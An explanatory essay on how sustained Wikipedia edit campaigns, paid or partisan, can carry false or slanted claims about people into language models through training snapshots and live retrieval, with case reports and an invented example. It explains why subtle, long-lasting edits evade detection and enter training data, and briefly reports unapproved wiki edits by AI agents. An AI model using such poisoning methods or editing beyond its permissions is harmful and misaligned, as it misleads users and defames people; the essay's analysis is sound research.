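# How sustained edit campaigns on reference sites shape what language models say about people

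## How an encyclopedia entry about a person reaches a model's answer

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia written and edited by unpaid volunteers. Readers open its more than 65 million articles nearly 15 billion times a month, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026). Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next word across a huge body of text, and developers have included Wikipedia in that text for years. Many chatbots also look up web pages while they compose an answer. Whoever controls the wording of an entry about a person can therefore have some influence over what chatbots say about that person.

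Some editors seek that control through an edit campaign, in which one or more people repeatedly edit entries over months or years to push them in one direction for money, politics or a personal quarrel. A campaign's effect depends on how Wikipedia settles disputes, and then on when and how other people copy the text.

### Edits, reverts and locks

Almost anyone can edit an entry, and the new version usually goes live at once. The site keeps every earlier version in a public history, and any other editor can revert the change by restoring one of them. Each entry also has a talk page, where editors argue over wording and sources.

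When editors repeatedly undo one another's changes, Wikipedians call it an edit war. Wikipedia's edit warring policy allows an editor at most three reverts on one page in 24 hours, with exceptions for undoing vandalism and clear violations of the rules on living people. Editors can break the ban on edit warring while staying within that limit, and a fourth revert just after the 24 hours end usually counts as a breach.

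The English edition has about 800 administrators, experienced volunteers whom other editors appoint. They can block accounts, delete pages and protect an entry, which means locking it against some or all editors. Neither they nor Jimmy Wales, who co-founded the site, get extra say over what an entry should contain. In November 2025 Wales objected to the entry "Gaza genocide", whose opening stated as fact that Israel was carrying out a genocide. He proposed text reporting that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected" that characterization. Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, quotes one editor's reply: "Show your homework and argue your position." Disputes over people's entries are often about the same choice, whether to state a claim as fact, attribute it to whoever makes it, or leave it out.

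If editors can't agree on the talk page, they can ask a third person for an opinion, go to a dispute noticeboard, or open a request for comment, which invites uninvolved editors to weigh in over about 30 days. Of the noticeboard's 2,520 cases through mid-2020, 2,134 closed without a result. The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of editors, issues binding decisions, but it rules only on editors' conduct, not on the wording of entries. Because nobody has the job of ruling that a sentence is wrong, a persistent editor who stays polite, cites sources and keeps clear of the revert limit can hold one in place for a long time.

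Most of these mechanisms were at work in autumn 2020 on the entries for two party leaders in British Columbia's provincial election, John Horgan and Andrew Wilkinson. Stanford's *Inauthentic Editing* (2021) reconstructs the dispute from the page histories. One account added a controversies section to Horgan's entry and removed criticism from Wilkinson's. Its owner later wrote on a talk page that he was suing the provincial government. Experienced editors undid all the contentious additions to Horgan's entry.

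Wilkinson's entry did not get the same protection. An account with no earlier edits added a hostile quotation about one of his past appointments, citing a 2001 print newspaper with no online copy. Another account replaced it with a flattering quotation but kept the citation, and the researchers could not tell which quotation was real, if either was. The second account also deleted "failed to" from a sentence about a speech on renting, which reversed the sentence's meaning, and described the edit as adding a citation.

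An administrator then locked Wilkinson's entry until November 1, a week after the vote. The lock stopped the edit war, but it also kept the hostile quotation in the introduction while the entry averaged more than 1,400 views a day. Stanford's researchers still judged that Wikipedia "largely works", since editors and an automated program undid crude vandalism within hours or even seconds. Less obvious edits probably matter more for language models, because anyone who copied Wilkinson's entry during the lock also copied the quotation.

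### The rules, and an invented professor

All Wikipedia entries must follow three core rules. Neutrality means representing the significant views published in reliable sources fairly and in proportion. Verifiability means that readers can check a statement against a published source, and editors must cite a source for anything someone is likely to challenge. The third rule, no original research, bars editors from publishing their own findings. Wikipedia calls a publication reliable if editors have agreed that it may support statements in entries, and editors keep a public list rating the outlets they argue about most.

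Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons requires editors to delete a contentious claim about a living person immediately, without waiting for discussion, if it has no source or a poor one. This applies to praise as well as accusations. Whoever adds or restores a claim must supply the evidence for it. Tabloid stories alone are not enough, and editors may not use trial transcripts or other court records to support assertions about a living person. An allegation against a public figure belongs in the entry only if several reliable outside sources have documented it, and editors must word it as an allegation and include any denial. For people who are not public figures, editors must seriously consider leaving out an accusation of crime unless a court has convicted the person. Anyone in a significant dispute with a person should not edit that person's entry.

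In this invented example, Ines Varrold is a chemistry professor whose university opened an inquiry into one of her papers in 2022. The inquiry cleared her. In January 2023 an editor with a grudge adds this sentence to her entry: "In 2022 an inquiry found that Varrold had fabricated data." The footnote cites a local newspaper story that reported only that the inquiry had begun.

Under the policy, any editor who notices the problem should delete the sentence on sight. But noticing it requires reading the newspaper story, and most visitors will see a sentence with a footnote and move on. Suppose one editor does delete it. The original editor restores it, then backs himself up on the talk page with a sockpuppet, a second account he runs while posing as someone else. The sentence stays up for most of the next five months. In June 2023 another editor finds the university's published result and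 rewrites the sentence to say that the inquiry cleared Varrold. An administrator blocks both of the original editor's accounts. The correction fixes the Wikipedia article but doesn't change copies made earlier.

### Training text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the training program compares the model's prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers usually take their Wikipedia text from a snapshot, a copy of the site as it was on one date.

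The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data, gives the data's dates in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its general web collection runs to the end of December 2024, but its Wikipedia text stops in March 2023 because the developers carried it over from an older corpus, Dolma. That text was more than two and a half years old when they published the report. It would contain the false sentence about Varrold, if the sentence was up on the day of the copy, but not the fix. It would probably give little hint of a dispute, since the reverts are in the page history, the argument is on the talk page, and the developers stripped the markup editors use for footnotes and warning banners.

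Some simple arithmetic explains why sustained campaigns are the ones to worry about here. If a sentence stands for a share *p* of the year, a snapshot from a random day contains it with probability *p*. Vandalism that lasts five hours has *p* = 5/8,760, or about 0.06 percent. A campaign that keeps its sentence up 60 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance. If three developers take snapshots on independent dates, the chance that at least one of them copies the sentence is 1 − (1 − 0.6)³, or about 94 percent. (The dates are not really independent if developers reuse an existing file, in which case they all get the sentence or none does.)

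OpenAI's GPT-3 is the best-known historical example of a developer giving Wikipedia extra weight in training. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), English Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion of the roughly 500 billion tokens in the dataset. OpenAI gave it 3 percent of the training mix, about five times its share by size, because the company sampled more often from sources it viewed as higher quality. It trained GPT-3 on the Wikipedia text 3.4 times over, but on less than half of the filtered web text.

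Among more recent developers, the Allen Institute gave Wikipedia essentially no extra weight, while the Japanese project behind the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gave it a sampling weight of 8. The project's developers chose that weight after trying 13 candidate mixtures on a smaller model and comparing scores on Japanese-language tests. For their English web text, they used a weight of 4 for pages with the highest educational-quality scores, 1 for the middle group and 0 for the rest. Patents and Reddit posts also got an 8, so the weight reflects a judgment about whole collections and is not evidence that any particular biography is accurate.

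| Training mix | Wikipedia's share if every source counted equally | Share in the actual mix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* | 0.6% | 3% |
| *Olmo 3* | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| LLM-jp-4, first phase, from the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | about 0.06% | about 0.4% |

The equal-count column and the LLM-jp-4 share are calculated from the published token counts and weights. The two newer rows include some text from Wikibooks, Wikipedia's sister site for textbooks.

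Wikipedia's share of training data has shrunk mainly because the rest of the web text has grown into the trillions of tokens. That share is a poor measure of how much an entry matters for a little-known chemist like Varrold, because hers may be one of a handful of documents that mention her. A head of state's entry competes with a vast number of news stories. Researchers have studied whether one sentence leaves a measurable trace in a model through training experiments and data attribution, which estimates which training documents most affected a prediction.

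Other open projects vary as much. Wikipedia is the largest single component of *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open collection that favors permissively licensed text. The Swiss project behind *Apertus* (2025) included a separate cleaned Wikipedia set of 33 billion tokens. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists no separate Wikipedia source in the successor's new text mixture, but the new models were built from the finished weights of the earlier ones. Dropping a source from later training does not remove what a model has already learned from it, though further training may weaken that learning. As Xu and colleagues point out, the most capable models are available only through proprietary interfaces, so outsiders mostly have to guess where those models would fall in such a table.

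The June 2023 correction does not change a model already trained on the March snapshot, because the model's weights were computed from that file and are not linked to the live entry. For a model to reflect the correction, the developer has to train the existing one further or train a new one. Even a new model will learn the false sentence if the developer reuses the March snapshot.

### Retrieval

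Retrieval means fetching web pages when someone asks a question. The chatbot runs a search and copies passages from the results into the model's input next to the question, and the model writes its answer from both. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* makes the same point about worked examples in a prompt, which steer the output without updating the weights. A retrieved entry affects the current conversation, and the next search can return a different version.

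Corrections can therefore reach a model's answer quickly. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, offers a feed that returns the latest version of an entry on request, another that streams changes as they happen, and full downloads refreshed every hour. Its partners include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, though the announcement does not specify which feeds each company uses or for what purpose. A system that fetches the live entry could pick up Varrold's correction within seconds, while one that relies on a stored copy will keep the old version until its next refresh.

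False edits can reach chatbot answers just as fast. Vandalism that stays up for five hours will almost never be captured in a snapshot, but any chatbot that fetches the entry during that time may repeat it. A campaign has to last to affect a model's weights, while one aimed at retrieved answers only needs its edits to be up when people are asking, for instance in the week before an election. How often this matters in practice depends partly on how often chatbots cite Wikipedia, which auditors have tried to count.

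Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Varrold in December 2026. If its model was trained on the March 2023 snapshot and search is off, it may report that she fabricated data. With search on, the same chatbot can read the current entry and report that the inquiry cleared her. Neither answer is guaranteed, because the model may not have learned the claim from the snapshot, and if it did, the current entry contradicts what it learned.

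### News stories, panels and copies

People and programs that reuse an entry also spread its text. Stanford researchers note that Google's knowledge panels, the boxes that appear beside search results, use the first paragraph of Wikipedia articles. Voice assistants also draw on Wikipedia, other websites republish whole entries, and reporters on deadline take background from entries.

Suppose a reporter writes a short profile of Varrold in February 2023 and repeats the line about fabricated data without checking it. The June correction does not change the profile. Web crawlers, which collect pages for training sets, can now gather the claim under a newspaper's name, and a chatbot can retrieve the profile as a seemingly independent source. The editor with the grudge can also return in July, under a new account, and cite the profile in Varrold's entry. This is circular sourcing, in which an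 outside publication repeats a claim from an entry and an editor then cites that publication to support the entry. Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons warns editors against it, but the new footnote will look better than January's because the newspaper actually printed the claim.

Developers remove duplicates before training, which helps with some of this. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute removed exact copies from its web collection, then grouped near-identical pages and kept the most recently crawled page from each group. However, the most recently crawled page may not be the most recently edited one. A republished copy of Varrold's old entry differs from the corrected entry by a single sentence, so the program could well group the two and keep the old copy if it was crawled last. The reporter's profile is a separate document in different words, so it stays in the data either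 way.

Text also flows from models back to Wikipedia. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, compared yearly versions of articles from 2018 to 2025 and tracked words that language models favor. They estimate an influence of about 1 percent in certain categories and caution that the figure depends on which words are chosen. Their categories were subjects such as physics, philosophy and sports, so the result is weak evidence about biographies. Still, an editor could ask a chatbot for background on Varrold, get the old claim, and put it back in the entry.

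### What different kinds of evidence can show

Because page histories are public, a case report can establish which account changed a sentence, when, and how long the change stood. It usually cannot establish who was behind the account, unless the person volunteers it, as one editor did in British Columbia. It also cannot show how common such cases are. That takes statistical studies of many entries, editors or citations, and their results can be ambiguous. For example, editor concentration, the degree to which a few accounts make most of the edits or wrote most of the surviving text, may equally be a sign of a campaign or of a few people who care about the subject.

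In an experiment, researchers can train two copies of a model on text that differs only in the disputed sentence, or give a finished model two conflicting pages, and then attribute the difference in answers to what they changed. Such experiments provide the best evidence of cause, but the models in training experiments are often much smaller than the ones people use, and the doctored text may be cruder or more frequent than what a real campaign could produce.

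Audits put questions to working chatbots and check the answers against the public record. They catch false statements about real people but mostly can't trace them to their origin. If a chatbot tells an auditor that Varrold fabricated data, the auditor can't tell from the answer alone whether this is an inherited error, which the model took from a source, or an invented error, which no source contained.

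## Case reports of paid editing and long edit wars

Investigators have usually needed sources outside Wikipedia's page histories, such as a former employee, an invoice or an editor's social media posts, to find out who wanted an edit and whether anyone paid for it. The evidence about the edits is therefore often much firmer than the evidence about motives.

### Paid editing

The case usually cited is that of Bell Pottinger, a London public relations firm. In 2011, reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, posed as agents for Uzbekistan's government and cotton industry seeking help with the country's image. Executives at the firm told them it could deal with unwelcome material on Wikipedia. After the story ran that December, volunteers searched the page histories, and Wikipedia suspended about ten accounts linked to the firm. Bell Pottinger acknowledged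 editing for clients and said its staff had done nothing illegal, but Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales accused it of "ethical blindness".

Wikipedia's guidelines already discouraged people from editing about their clients when the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the site, began requiring paid editors to disclose who was paying them in 2014. An agency can now stay within the rules by naming its client and proposing changes on the talk page. Other editors will probably turn down the flattering ones, so an agency that still wants them made has to hide its involvement.

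Portland Communications, another London firm, did exactly that, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires*, published in January 2026. Portland already had a record of editing Wikipedia, so it hired a middleman to do the work. Six former employees who were involved in some of the work told the Bureau that Qatar, then preparing to host the 2022 World Cup, had started asking the firm to make criticism in the country's entry less prominent. One of them said, "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught."

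The Bureau found that the edits added caveats to negative press coverage or buried it under friendlier material, and that they obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Neither Portland nor Qatar responded to the Bureau.

Anyone can check whether the text changed, but the claim that Qatar commissioned the edits rests on six sources whom the Bureau does not name, because they had signed non-disclosure agreements and could lose their jobs. Six is a lot for a story like this, although colleagues at one firm can share the same mistaken impression.

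The same investigation covered edits for AGRA, an African farming program funded by the Gates Foundation, and edits that favored one side in Libya's divided government. The Bureau says the AGRA edits removed criticism and independent evaluations of the program's performance. Its analysis found a network of 26 sockpuppets, which Wikipedia eventually banned "under suspicion of paid editing", as quoted in U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism*. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the food industry, adds that Wikipedia reverted the edits once the violations came out. A ban like this establishes only a suspicion of payment, because volunteers can compare the accounts' habits and conclude that one person runs them, but they can't see that person's financial records.

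Someone with twenty-six accounts can switch between them to exceed Wikipedia's limit of three reverts in 24 hours without anyone noticing, because the limit applies to a person but other editors can only see accounts. They can also make a view look like the consensus by supporting it from a few of the accounts on a talk page.

Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the Bureau that professionals prefer small, incremental changes because those are likely to last longer. Suppose, hypothetically, that editors have a 50 percent chance each week of noticing a blatant deletion and a 1 percent chance of noticing a new caveat in the middle of a paragraph. The deletion will last two weeks on average and the caveat 100 weeks, and every snapshot taken for training text while the caveat is in place will include it.

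In March 2026 an account on Elon Musk's platform X posted a screenshot of the investigation and claimed it had exposed Wikipedia as "corrupt to its core". Musk endorsed the post. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism called this "a complete distortion" and said its story had shown how difficult it is to make paid edits against the rules. Its reporter had concluded that misinformation is hard to publish on Wikipedia. That seems right about false statements, which other editors can check against a source. But the Qatar edits mostly changed the order and emphasis of accurate statements, and a volunteer who checks one footnote at a time may find nothing wrong. If a chatbot retrieves only the top of an entry, moving a paragraph down the page could have the same effect as deleting it.

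The Bureau also helped uncover edits to the entry on Peter Mandelson, Britain's ambassador to the United States until September 2025. That month, as details emerged of his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, an account spent two days making changes that either reflected better on Mandelson or pushed the scandal down the page. The Bureau reported the account to Wikipedia's volunteers. According to Beutler Ink's *Is time running out for Wikipedia?*, the volunteers ran their own inquiry and banned two accounts in January 2026 for undisclosed paid editing, and the missing material was restored. Beutler Ink advises clients on Wikipedia, so it competes with firms that edit in secret. The bans do not establish that Mandelson commissioned the edits or knew about them.

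Epstein's Wikipedia entry is a rare case in which details of the fees became public. In a message found in his emails, his publicity team called Wikipedia "an important victory" and told him the entry was now "pretty tame". The Times of London attributes the work to Al Seckel, a writer on optical illusions. Neither he nor Epstein is alive to respond. Epstein complained to Seckel about a fee of $10,000 a month and about a price that had started at 20 and twice risen by 10, presumably in thousands of dollars.

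The page history suggests the edits achieved less than claimed. Bri, Kolbe and colleagues (2026), in *Global powers see Wikipedia as fundamental target for manipulation*, trace them to a single unregistered internet address. When that editor removed the entry from Wikipedia's category for sex offenders, another editor put it back, and the remaining changes were also later undone. Bri and colleagues, who write for The Signpost, a newspaper run by Wikipedia volunteers, object to The Times's description of the editing as "hacking", since anyone may edit the site, though a reader replied that the word came from the emails. People who sell Wikipedia edits have good reason to exaggerate what they achieved, so a client's emails are poor evidence of how long a change lasted.

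### Editors with a quarrel

Some people edit persistently for reasons other than money. An account called Philip Cross joined Wikipedia in 2004 and had made more than 100,000 edits by 2018, many of them to the entries of British politicians, journalists and activists. George Galloway, a left-wing former member of parliament whose entry the account edited, complained publicly, as did Craig Murray, a former ambassador. Murray pointed out that the account had edited almost every day for years and suggested that a team or a state agency might be running it. BBC reporters later established that Cross was a person living in England who normally went by another name. Some versions of Murray's theory could still be true, but no public evidence supports them.

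The better-founded complaint was that Cross had traded insults on Twitter with Galloway and others whose entries he was editing, despite Wikipedia's rule against editing the entry of someone you are in a dispute with. Cross acknowledged on Wikipedia that he had a conflict of interest over Galloway. In mid-2018 the Arbitration Committee barred him from editing anything about British politics after 1978. It also barred one of his critics from speculating about other editors' identities.

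The committee does not rule on wording, so it did not go through 14 years of edits to decide which were unfair. Some were probably good. Galloway is also famous enough that any model will have been trained on thousands of other pages about him, so one editor is likely to have little influence on how it describes him. That influence is likely to be greater for the academics and bloggers whose entries Cross edited, because less has been written about them.

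David Gerard, an author and longtime administrator of the English Wikipedia, has for years criticized cryptocurrency and LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. In 2024 a pseudonymous writer, Tracing Woodgrains, published *Reliable Sources*, a long investigation of his editing. Woodgrains accuses Gerard of slanting entries about people and communities he had quarrelled with, and of helping to shape outside writing about them that Wikipedia editors could then cite. He also describes Gerard's campaign to remove citations to outlets that editors had rated unreliable, and argues that the removals disproportionately affected views Gerard disliked.

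Wikipedia's records support part of this. In 2021 editors banned Gerard from the subject of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with close ties to LessWrong, so other volunteers had judged him too involved well before Woodgrains wrote anything. The records are less useful for judging why he removed citations. His edit summaries typically give the outlet's rating as the reason, and he has defended the removals as enforcement of decisions the community had already made. An editor with a grudge could leave the same page history as one who cared only about good sourcing. To tell which explanation fits, someone would have to check whether Gerard was equally strict when a poor source favored his own side. Woodgrains offers examples, but he is sympathetic to the people Gerard criticizes, so the examples he chose can't settle the question.

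When an editor removes a citation from a person's entry, another editor can then delete the sentence it supported for lack of a source. An editor who removes citations across thousands of entries influences which claims survive without writing any.

### Israel and Palestine

Editors have disputed Wikipedia's entries on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict for most of the site's history, and the Arbitration Committee has repeatedly opened cases about them since 2008. Only editors with at least 500 edits and accounts at least 30 days old may now edit these entries, and they get one revert a day instead of three. In January 2025, at the end of its fifth major case, the committee banned eight editors from the topic, including some from both sides. It also created a penalty that limits an editor to making no more than a third of their edits on the conflict.

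Both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict have had organized editing campaigns. In 2008 the website Electronic Intifada published emails in which CAMERA, a pro-Israel media monitoring group, recruited volunteers to edit Wikipedia entries about Israel. Wikipedia sanctioned several editors, and CAMERA said the effort was meant to correct inaccuracies. More recently, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee banned an editor for soliciting edits off the site. The editor had ties to a project of Tech for Palestine, an activist network.

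The most detailed accusations come from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism and supports Israel. The ADL has its own dispute with Wikipedia. In June 2024, editors agreed to treat it as generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. JTA, a Jewish news agency, covered their debate over whether the ADL was inaccurate or merely opinionated. More than 40 Jewish organizations then wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation to demand reform, Jewish Insider (2025) reports. When Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee announced its bans the next January, the ADL welcomed them and said that several "chief instigators of the campaign against ADL" were among those punished. This dispute doesn't make the ADL's evidence wrong, but it is a reason to examine its method closely.

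#### Editing for Hate, March 2025

The ADL's *Editing for Hate* alleged that about 30 "bad-faith" editors had worked together for years to play up criticism of Israel and play down Palestinian violence and antisemitism. The Washington Examiner's *ADL report accuses Wikipedia editors of antisemitic bias* (2025) reported that they were far more active than other groups of editors over the previous ten years. The ADL also said that a core of them bullied opponents, used "Zionist" as an insult, and made strings of harmless edits elsewhere to hide the biased ones.

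The evidence of coordination was largely about timing. The ADL counted how often the 30 editors made edits close together and compared them with other sets of editors, including those who had worked on entries about the Israel–Hamas war. Over the longer period, the 30 were much more likely to edit close together. In the most recent year, however, the war editors made more edits close together than the 30, according to Jewish Journal's *ADL*. This second result complicates the ADL's argument because it suggests that people who follow the same fast-moving news will edit at the same times even if they have never spoken to one another.

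Editors who never communicate can still make many near-simultaneous edits by chance. If two editors each change the same page once, at a random moment in a 16-hour waking day, the chance that their edits fall within an hour of each other is 1 − (15/16)², or about 12 percent. If both edit the page on 200 days over ten years, they will produce about 24 such pairs of edits. Real editors will produce more, because they get alerts about pages they follow and respond to each other's changes. Timing data can identify coordination only if the comparison group follows the same pages just as closely.

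After a preliminary review, the Wikimedia Foundation said that the ADL's data did not support its conclusions. Volunteers writing in The Signpost (2024) had already criticized an earlier report, not by the ADL, that also alleged bias against Israel. They objected to its complaint that administrators conceal their actions, because Wikipedia publicly logs edits, discussions and bans to the second. This is a fair point about the public record, but it does not address private channels, such as the emails CAMERA used to recruit its volunteers.

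Tech for Palestine, which the ADL had accused of running a systematic editing campaign, replied in November 2026 with *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia*. The group says it checked every ADL claim against the underlying edits and found that none was supported. It says the ADL did not identify any false fact or antisemitic content that the editors had added, and that the ADL misjudged Arabic-language entries because it relied on bad translations. On its own role, the group says the ADL's data show only 260 edits in eight months, none to the main entries on the conflict.

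Tech for Palestine is at least as partisan as the ADL, and its verdict that all of the ADL's claims are false deserves some suspicion. Its challenge to name one false fact also doesn't address most of the ADL's charge, which is about what editors left out and how they framed the rest. The number of edits is also a poor guide to their effect. According to the ADL, a single editor restructured the entry "Hamas" on October 10, 2023, three days after the group's attack on Israel, when the page was getting close to a million views a day. The editor moved most of the material on antisemitism, human shields, child combatants and human rights abuses to a much less popular entry, "Criticism of Hamas".

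Editors routinely split long entries, so the move may have an innocent explanation. A snapshot of the site contains both entries, so a model trained on it still gets the material, though apart from the main account of the group. But a chatbot that looks up "Hamas" and reads only the main entry may miss it.

#### Damage Done, October 2026

The follow-up, ADL's *Damage Done* (2026), examines what happened to the text after the bans. By the ADL's count, Wikipedia had barred six editors from the topic and three from the whole site, and nobody had systematically reviewed their work. On six prominent entries, including "Hamas", "Zionism" and "Gaza war", 91 percent of one banned editor's work was still live. The ADL says this editor had also removed forensic evidence of the October 7 atrocities, including evidence of sexual violence, from "Gaza war", and that no one had restored it. Israel National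 News' *ADL* (2026) reports these figures and the ADL's demand that the Wikimedia Foundation audit the banned editors' contributions.

Wikipedia's rules probably let text survive its author's ban. Anyone may revert an edit made in defiance of a ban without giving another reason, so volunteers can quickly remove a sockpuppet network's work. The rule doesn't cover what people wrote before they were banned. Those edits stay unless somebody argues against them one at a time, and the Arbitration Committee won't do that for the volunteers.

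It is harder to say whether 91 percent is alarming, because the figure needs a baseline, namely how much text by other busy editors survives on the same six pages. If about 90 percent of their text survives, the ADL has found nothing unusual about this editor, but if only 50 percent does, something is protecting this editor's text. The content of the surviving text also matters, since a prolific editor adds many dates, place names and footnotes that nobody disputes. The missing forensic evidence is a more serious finding than the percentage, because it is a specific omission that other people can check.

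A ban also removes the person most likely to defend the text. If a sentence survives even though opponents can now change it, either most editors accept it or someone else is defending it. The ADL believes others have taken over the defense. It identified 19 accounts still active on the topic, eight from the original group of about 30 and 11 new ones, and says the newcomers use quieter methods, such as hedging factual claims and rebuilding entries slowly. It also counted at least 89 reverts defending a skeptical framing in entries on sexual violence on October 7.

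One of its measures is weak. The ADL looked at 229 entries that at least two of the 19 accounts had edited and found that the 11 newcomers had made the latest edit on roughly six in ten. It treats the latest edit as "effectively the page's current text", but it usually isn't, because someone who corrects a comma leaves the rest of the entry as it was. The sample is also biased toward this result, since it includes only entries the accounts had worked on.

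The ADL also reports that coordinated activity fell by about 95 percent after its first publication, amid pressure from Congress, federal agencies and the press. Attrition might account for nearly all of that drop. Thirty editors form 435 possible pairs and eight editors form 28, which is 94 percent fewer. If the ADL counted pairs of people editing at around the same time, its count would fall by about this much even if the eight who remained edited exactly as before. Outside pressure may well be why some of the others stopped. Tech for Palestine quotes the ADL's list of those pressures under the heading "The ADL admits it".

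#### Jimmy Wales and "Gaza genocide"

The two camps also disagree about Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales. In November 2025, he asked editors to attribute the accusation in the entry "Gaza genocide" instead of stating it as fact. He presented this as a matter of neutrality, since governments and legal bodies are divided on the question. Tech for Palestine calls his request "a clear abuse of power" and wants him to leave the Wikimedia Foundation's board. It points out that he received a $900,000 prize from an Israeli foundation and has described himself as a strong supporter of Israel. It also says he tried again in November 2026 with the entry "Zionism".

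His sympathies are a reason to check his argument carefully, but nobody can judge from them whether the opening was neutral. He also made the proposal in public, under his own name, where other editors could and did reject it. If founders and advocacy groups are going to lobby over an entry, doing it openly is much better than using 26 anonymous accounts. The risk of public lobbying is that it may drive volunteers away. His remarks made international news, and editors who disagree with a famous man and several members of Congress may decide to work on something else.

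### A whole edition under one group's control

All the campaigns described so far met opposition because the English Wikipedia has enough editors to resist them, but smaller editions may not. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill, 2024) describes how a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia from at least 2011 until 2020 and used it to spread far-right bias and disinformation. Entries on the Second World War were among the worst affected. They played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the war, and for a time softened the account of Jasenovac, the movement's largest concentration camp.

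The group kept control by using its members' powers as administrators. When other editors objected, members reverted their changes and blocked their accounts, and the people who might have voted the administrators out left or lost the ability to vote. The problem was publicly known by 2013, when Croatia's education minister warned students not to rely on the site. Editors from other Wikipedia projects ended the group's control only in 2020, and the Wikimedia Foundation published an outside expert's assessment of the damage the following year.

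Kharazian and colleagues asked why the Serbian edition, which is similar in size, age and language and faced similar pressures, had largely escaped. They interviewed members of both communities and others who worked across Wikipedia's projects. They concluded that three things together made the Croatian edition vulnerable. Nationalists saw it as worth controlling, its early leaders were slow to give newcomers authority, and it relied on personal relationships where the Serbian edition had formal rules. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study compared only two editions and relied on interviewees' recollections. A few determined individuals who happened to be Croatian could have produced the same result.

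Of these cases, the Croatian one gives the strongest reason to expect an effect on trained models. If nobody can revert a slanted entry, every snapshot of the edition from those years will contain it. Croatian also has far less text online than English, so an encyclopedia makes up a larger share of what a model can learn from in that language. A model trained on an old copy of the Croatian edition could still pick up this material long after editors have begun to repair it.

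### The campaigns nobody caught

Exposed campaigns are probably a misleading sample of all campaigns. If crude and careful campaigns are equally common, and investigators and volunteers catch 80 percent of the crude ones but 10 percent of the careful ones, then crude campaigns will make up about 89 percent of the known cases. Anyone who studies only those cases will conclude that most campaigns are crude and that Wikipedia's defenses work well against them. Bell Pottinger boasted to strangers, and at least six former Portland employees were willing to talk. An editor who works alone, never posts about it and changes one sentence a month might leave nothing for a reporter to find.

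Investigators can also mistake ordinary editing for a campaign. People who go looking for campaigns usually have a grievance, and with hundreds of thousands of edits to search, they can find a suspicious pattern in almost anyone's history. The ADL was in a dispute with the editors it investigated, Murray was a critic of British foreign policy who disliked how Wikipedia covered people like him, and Woodgrains was defending a community he belonged to. The Bureau had less at stake, which is one reason to give its investigations more weight.

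New kinds of editor may also make old detection habits less useful. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported unapproved edits by AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). None of the edits were on pages visible to general readers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

The ADL and Tech for Palestine both say that Wikipedia feeds the major chatbots and that this is a large part of why the fight over it matters. Neither has measured a change in a trained model, nor did the investigators in the other cases. Testing the claim on the entry "Hamas", for example, would require training one model on a snapshot from before October 10, 2023, and another on a snapshot from just after, with everything else in the training data held fixed. Comparing two commercial chatbots from before and after that date would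 not isolate the effect of the edits, because the news itself changed so much that week.

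## Studies of how few editors write contested entries

A small minority of contributors does most of the editing almost everywhere on Wikipedia, including on uncontested entries. A high concentration of editing is therefore weak evidence of a campaign, and different measures of concentration can give very different results for the same entry.

### Who makes the edits

The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income and wealth. It is 0 when every editor has made the same number of edits and gets close to 1 when one editor out of many has made nearly all of them. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*, give the formula as

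G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where xᵢ is the number of edits by editor i, n is the number of editors, and x̄ is the average number of edits per editor.

Suppose nine editors have made one edit each to an entry and a tenth has made 91. The tenth editor differs from each of the others by 90 edits, and all the other differences are zero. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 2 × 9 × 90 = 1,620. The average is 10 edits per editor, so the denominator is 2 × 10² × 10 = 2,000, and G = 0.81.

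An entry where one person made most of the edits can have almost the same Gini coefficient, about 0.80, as an entry with 85 one-time editors and 15 editors who made 100 edits each. One person could control the wording of the first entry, while the 15 regulars on the second might have argued over it for years. The coefficient also can't exceed 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of editors, so an entry with two editors never gets above 0.5, even if one of them made 999 of its 1,000 edits. That makes it a poor measure for the biography of a little-known person, which may have had only a handful of editors.

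In *Early Onset of Structural Inequality in the Formation of Collaborative Knowledge, Wikipedia*, Yun, Lee and Jeong (2018) calculated the coefficient for 863 Wikimedia projects, using data up to March 2016. The projects include the language editions of Wikipedia and sister sites such as Wiktionary. The average reached about 0.8 by a project's first 10,000 edits and stayed high afterwards. The busiest editors tended to remain the busiest. In one comparison, 58.1 percent of the top tenth of editors over a run of 10,000 edits were still in the top tenth over the next 10,000.

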